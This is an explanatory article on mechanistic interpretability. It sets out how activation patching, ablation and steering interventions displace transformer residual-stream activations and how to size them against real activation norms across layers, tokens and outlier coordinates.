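# Sizing activation patches and perturbations against real transformer activation norms

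## Residual stream activations and the interventions made on them

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, predict the next piece of a text by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which computations a trained network carries out, often alter an activation partway through a run and observe how the prediction changes. They copy in an activation from another text, delete the output of one component, or add a vector they have chosen. Each of these interventions moves the activation by some distance. A change that is tiny compared with the model's ordinary activations may do nothing, whatever its content, and a huge one may ruin the prediction for reasons unrelated to its content. Sizing an intervention means measuring that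 distance against real activations and choosing it deliberately.

### The running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it holds a vector of fixed width d, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. The vector starts as a stored vector for that token, called its embedding. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position alone. Each block computes an output of the same width and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and earlier blocks affect later ones by adding to it.

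Write x_l for the residual stream at one position before block l, and f_l for the block itself. Then

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(norm(x_l))

where norm is a rescaling step described below. (An attention block also takes in the vectors at other positions, which the formula leaves out.) Apply the formula repeatedly and the stream at any depth turns out to be the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last block the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

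Each block only adds to the residual stream, so subtracting the stream before a block from the stream after it gives that block's contribution. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures layer contributions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 this way. Subtracting the original stream from the modified one likewise expresses every intervention as a vector.

Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because normalization comes before the block, inside the branch. The original transformer normalized after each addition, but pre-norm is now more common, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes. Some large open-weight models of 2026 depart from the single sum. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists attention residuals in Kimi K3 and hyper-connections in DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's Hy4. With attention residuals, according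 to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the hidden state is a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs, so the model can increase or decrease the weight of an earlier contribution. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams in parallel and mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to such models. The formulas here apply to the single sum.

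### What a block receives

Two kinds of normalization are common. LayerNorm subtracts from each coordinate the mean of all d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, restate the part before the learned scale geometrically. Remove the component of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), shrink or stretch the remainder to length 1, and multiply by √d. RMSNorm skips the removal of the mean:

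RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ √d · x / ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, or its activation norm, γ is the learned scale, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The two procedures agree, apart from the learned shift, when a vector's coordinates already average zero. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the residual stream has, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean makes little difference in practice.

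Dividing by length removes any difference in scale between vectors that point the same way. With d = 2 and γ ignored, RMSNorm sends both (3, 4) and (30, 40) to about (0.85, 1.13). In Llama 3 8B, every vector has length √4096 = 64 after this division, whatever its original length. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which is negligible for vectors of ordinary length.) The learned scale γ cannot restore the original length because it is the same for every token. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) write in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the next block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

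The length of x_l still matters, because the block receives a normalized copy but the model adds the block's output to the full-length original. If x_l were ten times longer, f_l(norm(x_l)) would stay the same, but adding it would change the stream's direction much less. The norm typically grows with depth, and Csordás and colleagues give this as the reason it is harder for later layers to change the stream's direction.

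### Interventions as displacements

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a typical procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of an MLP block, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites that block's output with the saved one. The experimenter then measures how far the logits have moved between "Rome" and "Paris", and repeats the process for every block of interest. The experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or something smaller, such as the output of a single attention head (an attention block adds up the outputs of several parallel heads).

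Suppose a component normally adds c to the residual stream x, and the experimenter replaces c with c′. Because the stream is a sum, it changes by Δ = c′ − c at that point, and every later block computes from x + Δ. Patching the whole stream is the case where c = x. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) adds a coefficient α, the fraction of the way the output moves from its clean value to the donor's, which gives Δ = α(c′ − c). When α is above 1, the output moves past the donor's value.

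Ablation tries to remove a component rather than swap its content. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another, randomly drawn text. To compare these methods, we can split the output into its mean and the part that varies with the input, c = μ + δ, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ. We can then calculate how far each method typically moves the output from the length of μ and the root-mean-square length of δ, written σ.

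| Intervention | Displacement Δ | Root-mean-square length |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −μ − δ | √(‖μ‖² + σ²) |
| Mean ablation | −δ | σ |
| Resample ablation, independent text | δ′ − δ | √2 · σ |
| Patching with coefficient α | α(c′ − c) | α times the distance between the two activations |
| Adding a vector v with strength α | αv | α‖v‖ |

Three ways of "removing" the same head move the residual stream by different distances. A donor prompt that shares most of its words with the original usually produces a smaller displacement than an unrelated text, because δ′ is then closer to δ.

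The last row of the table is the basis of activation steering. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes steering methods as adding behaviour-specific directions, which experimenters may derive from hand-made signals or pairs of contrasting behaviours. Adding random noise has the same form, but the vector has no intended content. An intervention at several token positions has one displacement per position.

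The length of Δ alone does not determine how much damage an ablation does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. It tests this on the standard indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The order of these three matches the order of their lengths in the table, provided ‖μ‖ is larger than σ. But the mean is the constant closest to the component's actual values in mean square, so the optimal constant displaces the stream at least as far as the mean does,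 yet it does only about a third of the damage.

Li and Janson attribute the excess to what they call spoofing. Any replacement deletes information about the input, but some also insert false information, or combinations that never occurred in the model's training.

The starting point of a displacement also matters. Interpretability researchers distinguish "denoising", which patches an activation from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, from "noising", which patches a corrupted activation into a clean run. For a given component, the two displacements have equal length and opposite direction, but Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, noising detects A because corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising misses it because restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted.

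### Measuring what happened to the output

One way to compare the altered run with the original is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen rival, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends it for patching, and rescales it so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to the clean one. The paper found that the probability of the answer can fail to reveal components that hurt performance. However, the logit difference doesn't measure changes in the logits of any other tokens.

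KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. With P for the original next-token probabilities and Q for the altered ones,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For small changes it grows with the square of the shift in the logits: halve the shift and the KL divergence falls to about a quarter. A graph of KL divergence against perturbation size therefore starts out flat even for a model with no special tolerance of small perturbations, which is worth remembering when a paper reports a flat region.

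Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. An intervention can lower loss by luck, whereas KL divergence is never negative. Li and Janson measure damage with the ablation loss gap, which uses the intact model's predictions as the target instead of the true text.

The L2 distance at a late layer is the length of the difference between the original and altered residual streams, measured before the output. It includes changes that never affect the output probabilities, and its scale depends on the length of the activations at that layer. To account for scale when they skip a layer, Csordás and colleagues divide the resulting change in a later layer's contribution by the length of that contribution in the unmodified run.

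### Features and sparse autoencoders

Interest in directions comes largely from the idea that a model represents properties of its input, such as the language of a text or the presence of a name, as directions in activation space. Researchers call these properties, or the directions for them, features. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define superposition as a network's use of this extra room to encode more features than it has neurons, along nearly orthogonal directions. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

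A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds x approximately as a fixed vector plus a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …, where a_j is the strength of latent j and f_j is its direction. Researchers treat the latents as candidate features. Interventions that use an SAE also change the activation by a vector Δ, which has a length and a direction. Deleting latent j from the stream gives Δ = −a_j f_j, and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives a Δ equal to the reconstruction error.

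### One vector, two interventions

Suppose a researcher adds the same vector, of length 10, to the residual stream at an early layer where the activation has norm 20, and at a late layer where it has norm 200. Norms within one model can easily differ that much. The relative perturbation size, ρ = ‖Δ‖/‖x‖, is 0.5 at the early layer and 0.05 at the late one. If the vector is at right angles to both activations, it turns the early one by about 27 degrees and the late one by about 3, and the next block's input depends mostly on the activation's direction. If the output changes only with the early addition, the researcher has therefore learned little about where the model uses the vector's content.

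Some recent work fixes the size of the perturbation in advance. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) multiplies a unit vector by a set fraction, or dose, of the mean residual norm at the perturbed positions, so the same dose gives the same relative perturbation at every layer. It also runs random directions at the same dose for comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales a steering vector to the distance between the activations in matched "correct" and "shuffled" runs, to test whether the direction still works over a distance that real activations cover.

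## How large real activations are, by layer, token and dimension

To set a dose as a fraction of the activation norm, an experimenter needs to know that norm. It varies by layer and token, and a handful of coordinates can account for most of it, so a single figure for a whole model is a poor guide to the size of any particular activation.

### Growth with depth

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the norm of its residual stream grows by about 4.5% in each, averaged over positions other than the first. Compounded over the full stack this gives 1.045^48 ≈ 8.3, roughly an eightfold rise. (The curve is closest to exponential between layers 5 and 41, a stretch that accounts for a factor of about 4.9 at this rate.)

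A plausible explanation for the growth is that under LayerNorm it is easier to overwrite old information than to cancel it. Suppose an early block has added a vector v, and removing it in a later block would improve the prediction. The later block has to add −v at full length, but its input is normalized and doesn't include that length. It therefore produces the same output for a stream of norm 100 containing v at length 10 and a stream of norm 200 in the same direction containing v at length 20. If that output subtracts 10, it removes all of v from the first stream but only half from the second. Overwriting doesn't require knowing the length of v. If each layer adds new features at slightly greater length than the last, the old ones shrink as a share of the total. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same problem, noting that a layer can match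 the stream's norm only on average across tokens, so its output is too small or too large whenever a token's norm is unusual.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activation norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean, and across all eight models it tested, at most 14.6%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found little variation within a layer, in seven models. A block whose output was scaled for the average norm would therefore often cancel v to within about 10%, which weakens the explanation. The norm also falls with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI, so large-scale cancellation must be possible.

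The growth in norm with depth comes at least partly from the weights. When GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks receive random vectors normalized to the same length at every layer, their output norms grow between layers 30 and 43 at about the rate seen in real text. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights usually applied in training, should discourage such growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that the extra norm comes from γ, the learned scale in the normalization step, which developers often exempt from weight decay. *LayerRoPE* (2026) hypothesizes that γ encodes how deep in the network a layer sits.

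The growth rate also constrains the direction of what the layers add. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a contribution at right angles to it must have √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30 of the stream's norm, while one pointing exactly along it needs only 0.045. The block outputs in GPT-2 XL are much too short for the first case, so they must lie partly along the stream. Csordás and colleagues measured the angle directly in Llama 3.1 70B. In much of the first half of the network, the contributions point somewhat against the stream. From the middle onwards they point along it, strengthening features that are already there. Around the same depth they shrink sharply relative to the stream's norm, and they grow again only in the last few layers.

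Norms also grow across the layers of newer models, but by different amounts. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a 4.4-fold rise over the layers it analysed in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model, against 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) sampled five layers in each of three models, excluding the final ones, and found rises of 8.8-fold in Llama, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 3.1-fold in GPT-J. The absolute norms differed even more, with those in GPT-J and Pythia 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama at each of the five layers. A perturbation length taken from a paper on one model can therefore be negligible or enormous in another.

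Gemma-2-2B probably grows so little because of its architecture. Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compared this design with pre-norm by training models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. In pre-norm models the variance of the activations grows linearly with depth at the start of training, but training soon makes the growth exponential. If each block's output has a roughly constant variance β, however, then

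Var(x_{l+1}) ≈ Var(x_l) + β

and growth stays close to linear. The norm goes with the square root of the variance, so over most of the network, doubling the depth multiplies the norm by only about 1.4. At 4.5% a layer, going from layer 24 to layer 48 multiplies it by 2.9.

### The first token

The averages for GPT-2 XL leave out the first position, which holds a special beginning-of-text token. The norm at that position rises sharply in the early layers and then follows a different curve from the norms at other positions. The argument about cancellation doesn't apply to the first token, because it can attend only to itself. If it is always the same token, its activations are the same in every text, so training can fit later blocks to subtract exactly the right amount.

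In many models, the extra length at the first position comes almost entirely from massive activations, which are extremely large values in one or a few coordinates at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of the second layer adds these values in a single step. Later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those coordinates, so the total hardly changes through the middle of the network. The MLP block of the second-to-last layer then adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign, and the norm returns to the ordinary range. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found an equally abrupt start at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and a stable norm through the middle layers. Kim and colleagues use "massive activations"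 for exponential growth in general, but this sudden jump at a few tokens is different from growth of a few per cent per layer at all tokens.

Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its content. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position and found that over 98% developed massive activations in each of seven models. Qwen3-4B does not add a beginning-of-text token, and its first ordinary token develops them instead. An experimenter who leaves out the beginning-of-text token may therefore be perturbing a first word with a very large norm.

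In Sun and colleagues' explanation, the first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns almost any token towards one particular direction, s. The MLP block then squares the input's component along s and multiplies the result by a very large factor. Full stops and newlines can also be turned towards s because, in early layers, many attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

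The squaring in this account assumes that the MLP's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this to be approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's normalized input. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the four other tokens, coordinate 894 stayed between about −0.8 and 1.0. To test whether this coordinate was the cause, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value into coordinate 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but moving the same value into coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not. Their analysis also predicts that the output grows with the square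 of the input value once that value is large, so the two papers disagree about what triggers the amplification but not about the amplification itself.

Massive activations usually appear together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. After RMSNorm, a vector dominated by a few coordinates is close to zero in all the others. The ratios between the dominant coordinates are nearly fixed, so the attention block receives almost the same vector from every such token. Sun and colleagues argue that this gives heads a stable place to send attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer immediately after massive activations appear.

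Attention sinks can exist without activation spikes. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time. The standard pre-norm model had a largest activation of 3,818. Normalizing block outputs as well reduced this to 520, while the proportion of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7% and prediction quality improved slightly. The size of the spike also depends on ordinary training settings. It reached 12,275 without weight decay and was 1,848 after training on twice as much data.

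Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give the norm at the first position relative to ordinary positions, at the layer where this ratio peaks, for sixteen models. These are seven of them:

| Model | Peak relative norm of the first token | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 2 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25 | 5 |
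| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1 |

The low values for OLMo 2 fit the idea that normalizing outputs limits the spike, and Gahtan and colleagues have some causal evidence for it. In small Gemma-3 models that they trained briefly, the ratio reached 5.5 without output normalization and 1.5 with it. But Gemma-3-12B normalizes its outputs and reaches 11, so output normalization doesn't guarantee an ordinary first token. Some recent models still have massive activations, and *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 4 models among them. It also warns that running these models in 16-bit arithmetic makes the smallest directions of variation in the activations falsely appear to be zero.

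### A few large coordinates

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, but some dimensions of the residual stream are also unusually large at ordinary tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, summarizes the history of these findings. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported that a few "rogue" dimensions distort cosine similarities between activations, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing a small set of outlier dimensions disrupts the model. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described outliers that emerge as models get larger. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues drew attention to the extreme values at particular tokens, which, in Shi and colleagues' summary, can act like a fixed bias added to the computation.

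Dettmers and colleagues found individual coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. It is surprising that outliers line up with coordinates at all, because every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices that training could have learned in any rotated coordinate system, with the same results. A large feature should therefore spread over many coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each, or about 1/36 for d = 1,280.

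In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) counted outlier activations in a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. Following Dettmers, they defined an outlier as any single value above 6 in absolute size. Over about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, and the number grew with depth.

The threshold of 6 suited their models, but it doesn't carry over well to others. In a model whose activations are ten times larger, a typical coordinate could exceed it. Within one model, the number of coordinates above the threshold would rise just because the norm grew. Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and does not change when all the values double. If the coordinate system were arbitrary, the values within an activation should look like draws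 from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

They then tested possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm treats coordinates individually, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. They also considered rounding error, since adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision. They ruled it out because rotating the residual stream of a trained model barely changed the loss.

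Finally, Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the blocks computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the heavy tails almost vanished, though the model performed just as well. The remaining candidate cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. They call this conclusion provisional because they reached it by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimizer.

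Reblitz-Richardson's measurements show that the imbalance between coordinates varies widely across current models. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the 3,584 coordinates accounts for 59% of the variance of the residual stream. The largest share is 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. Shares as large as the first two spoil random baselines drawn to match the activations' covariance. The shares also depend on the token. Llama's outlier coordinate dominates at tokens in the text of a request, but not at the control token that ends the prompt.

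### What an average over tokens hides

Suppose a text has ten tokens, the first with an activation norm of 3,000 and the other nine with norms of 100. The mean norm is (3,000 + 9 × 100)/10 = 390, almost four times a typical token's norm. A perturbation set at 10% of the mean has a norm of 39, which is 39% of the activation norm at nine of the tokens and 1.3% at the first, so no token gets the intended 10%. The median norm is 100, the same as the norm of the nine ordinary tokens.

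In a longer text, the first token's large norm distorts the mean less, but the distortion shrinks much more slowly for statistics based on squares. In a 1,000-token text where the first token's norm is 310 times that of each other token, the peak ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, the first token raises the mean norm by about 31%. It also contributes 99% of the sum of squared norms, which makes the root-mean-square norm almost ten times the norm of an ordinary token.

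Gahtan and colleagues averaged each passage's activations over its tokens, then compared layers to estimate how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. Fifteen of their sixteen models were below a reference value that assumes every layer adds something unrelated to the others, while Gemma-3-12B was 17% above it. When they scaled each token's activation to length 1 before averaging, Gemma-3-12B fell to 34% below the reference, in line with the rest. Llama-3.1-8B has a far larger spike, but the same scaling only moved its result from 24% to 41% below the reference, so the height of a spike alone does not predict how much it distorts an average.

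## Units for measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers report perturbation sizes in several units, and holding the size constant in one unit usually lets it vary in the others. In the table below, x is the original activation, Δ the change, x′ another real activation, σ_i the standard deviation of coordinate i, and Σ the covariance matrix of the coordinates.

| Unit | Formula | What equal values hold fixed | Where it fails |
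|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | δ = ‖Δ‖ | Distance moved in the stream | Norms differ by layer, token and model |
| Relative size | ρ = ‖Δ‖/‖x‖ | Distance as a share of the norm | A few large coordinates can dominate ‖x‖ |
| Rotation angle | θ between x and x + Δ | Change of direction | Ignores rescaling; large coordinates dominate it too |
| Per-dimension standard deviations | Δ_i/σ_i | Shift relative to each coordinate's spread | Ignores correlations between coordinates |
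| Mahalanobis distance | √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) | Shift relative to the spread in every direction | Needs accurate estimates of very small variances |
| Fraction of a real distance | ‖Δ‖/‖x′ − x‖ | Share of the distance to another activation | Depends on the choice of x′ |

### Converting between length and angle

Suppose an experimenter rotates x by an angle θ and keeps its length. The old and new activations are two equal sides of a triangle, and the third side is the distance between them:

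δ = 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2)

If a perturbation rotates x by an angle θ without changing its length, the perturbation's norm divided by ‖x‖ is ρ = 2 sin(θ/2). Adding a vector of the same relative size ρ at right angles to x turns it by a smaller angle, arctan ρ, because the addition also lengthens x.

| ρ | Angle if the norm stays the same | Angle if Δ is at right angles to x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
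| 0.5 | 29° | 27° |
| 1 | 60° | 45° |
| 2 | 180° | 63° |

A vector added along x doesn't turn it at all, so ρ alone does not fix the angle.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) measures the effect of typing errors in degrees, because typos rotated activations but left their norms about the same. One typo rotated the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, compared with a baseline angle of 34.6 degrees between different prompts. By the formula above, these angles correspond to ρ of 0.73 to 0.94 for the typo and 0.59 for the baseline.

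Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost 90 degrees apart, so a baseline of 34.6 degrees means that the activations have a lot in common. They partly share the dataset mean, which is the average of many activations. (LayerNorm instead subtracts the average of one activation's coordinates.) Subtracting the dataset mean before measuring changes both angles and ρ. Suppose the mean has length 80 and each activation is the mean plus an individual part of length 60 at right angles to it, giving a norm of 100. Two activations with unrelated individual parts are 50 degrees apart before subtraction and 90 degrees apart after it. A perturbation of length 10 has ρ = 0.10 before and 0.17 after. Subtracting the mean does not affect the other units in the table.

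The version without subtraction is the relevant one for the next block's input, because the normalization step acts on the whole activation. The version with subtraction compares the perturbation with the differences between real activations.

### What the next block receives

RMSNorm maps x to √d · x/‖x‖, leaving aside the learned scale. To find how a small Δ changes the result, write x̂ for x/‖x‖ and p = x̂ᵀΔ for the length of the part of Δ that lies along x. To first order only this part changes the norm, so ‖x + Δ‖ ≈ ‖x‖ + p. Therefore

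√d · (x + Δ)/(‖x‖ + p) ≈ √d · (x̂ + Δ/‖x‖ − p x̂/‖x‖)

Subtracting the original output, √d · x̂, leaves the change in the normalized vector:

(√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)Δ

The matrix I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes the part of Δ parallel to x, so the next block receives only the perpendicular part, divided by the norm. With d = 4,096, the normalized vector always has length 64. A perpendicular change of length 2 moves it by 6.4 when ‖x‖ is 20 and by 0.64 when ‖x‖ is 200. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) derives the same formula with an error of order √d · ρ², so the approximation is good when ρ is small. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that LayerNorm has the same structure after it subtracts the coordinate average.

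Multiplying x by a positive number leaves the next block's input unchanged, and rotating x by θ at constant norm moves the normalized vector by 2√d sin(θ/2), regardless of the norm of x. Both results are exact for perturbations of any size.

Gradient-based estimates can miss the projection. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that treating ‖x‖ as a constant when computing gradients leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged but removes the projection from its derivative. The resulting estimate counts the part of an intervention parallel to x as if it reached the next block.

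The parallel part still affects later layers because it stays in the residual stream. Suppose x has norm 20 and the next block adds a vector of length 4 at right angles, which turns the stream by 11.3 degrees. If an experimenter first stretches x to norm 21, the block adds the same vector but turns the stream by only 10.8 degrees. After one block, the stretch has caused a directional error of about half a degree. A rotation that moves x the same distance, 1, turns the stream by 2.9 degrees immediately.

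### One very large coordinate

An activation might have 4,096 coordinates, one of which always equals 300 while the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The varying coordinates together have a norm of 0.5 × √4095 ≈ 32, so the norm of the whole activation is √(300² + 32²) ≈ 302.

An experimenter now adds isotropic noise, which has no preferred direction, at ρ = 0.1. The noise has length 30, or about 0.47 per coordinate. The ordinary coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, so the "10%" noise is nearly as large as the signal in those coordinates. Without the outlier, 10% noise would have length 3.2, or 0.05 per coordinate.

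The angle is just as misleading. The noise rotates the whole activation by 5.7 degrees but rotates the 4,095 ordinary coordinates, taken together, by 43 degrees. If the experimenter instead adds the noise's full length, 30, to the outlier coordinate, the ordinary coordinates keep their proportions and shrink by about 9% after normalization.

Subtracting the dataset mean solves the problem here because the outlier is constant. The norm falls to 32, and noise at 10% of it is small again. Subtracting the mean doesn't help when the outlier varies between tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate holds 59% of the variance, so noise sized to the total spread is 1/√0.41 ≈ 1.6 times as large as noise sized to the spread of the other coordinates.

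Setting the noise in each coordinate to a fraction of that coordinate's standard deviation avoids both problems. At 0.1 standard deviations, the ordinary coordinates in the example receive noise of 0.05 each and the constant one receives none. This unit fails when coordinates are correlated. For example, if two coordinates each have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the changes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are both half a standard deviation per coordinate, but the first is an ordinary variation and the second almost never occurs in real activations.

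Mahalanobis distance distinguishes the two changes. It divides the component of Δ along each principal direction of the data by the standard deviation in that direction, then takes the Euclidean length of the result. The first change has a Mahalanobis length of 0.5 and the second about 7. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), a study of how to detect inputs unlike the training data, treats this distance as depending on a deviation's length and how the deviation is spread over the principal directions. Randomly rotating the deviations kept their length the same but greatly changed the contribution of the spread.

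Mahalanobis distance is much harder to estimate because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. For d = 4,096 that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer activations than dimensions. The directions with the smallest variance count most in the inverse and are the hardest to estimate. Mahalanobis distance also treats the data as a single cloud, so if real activations form two separate clusters, the empty space halfway between them counts as close to the mean. It can still help screen patched activations for unusual values.

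### Fractions of the distance between real activations

The distance between two real activations can serve as a unit that doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this unit in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, with multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. They took the activation at the last token of the rewritten prompt, after layer 54, and moved it part of the way towards its value under the original wording. The margin in the table is the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options.

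| Share of the distance covered | Mean gain in margin | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The margin increases almost in proportion to the distance covered. At 100%, the activation is one the model actually produced, though the rest of the run still comes from the rewritten prompt.

This unit depends on which distance the experimenter chooses. Steering vectors are often the average of many differences between activations from contrasting examples. This average can be much shorter than a typical difference, because differences that point in various directions partly cancel. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual differences had similar lengths across its datasets, but steering vectors had very different lengths. In the datasets where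 steering worked worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. Adding such a vector with a coefficient of 1 therefore moves an activation less than a quarter of the average distance between two contrasting activations. Scaling the vector up to that distance makes the perturbation size comparable with other datasets, but does not restore the components that cancelled in the average.

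### Rotation against rescaling at equal length

The derivation predicts that rotating an activation does much more damage than stretching or shrinking it by the same distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm. For each distance δ, they either rotated the activation in a random direction at constant norm or multiplied it by 1 + δ/‖x‖ or 1 − δ/‖x‖, chosen at random. They perturbed every token in each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically 15 to 25, and measured loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. The unperturbed loss was 4.107.

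| δ | Rise in loss from rescaling | Rise in loss from rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

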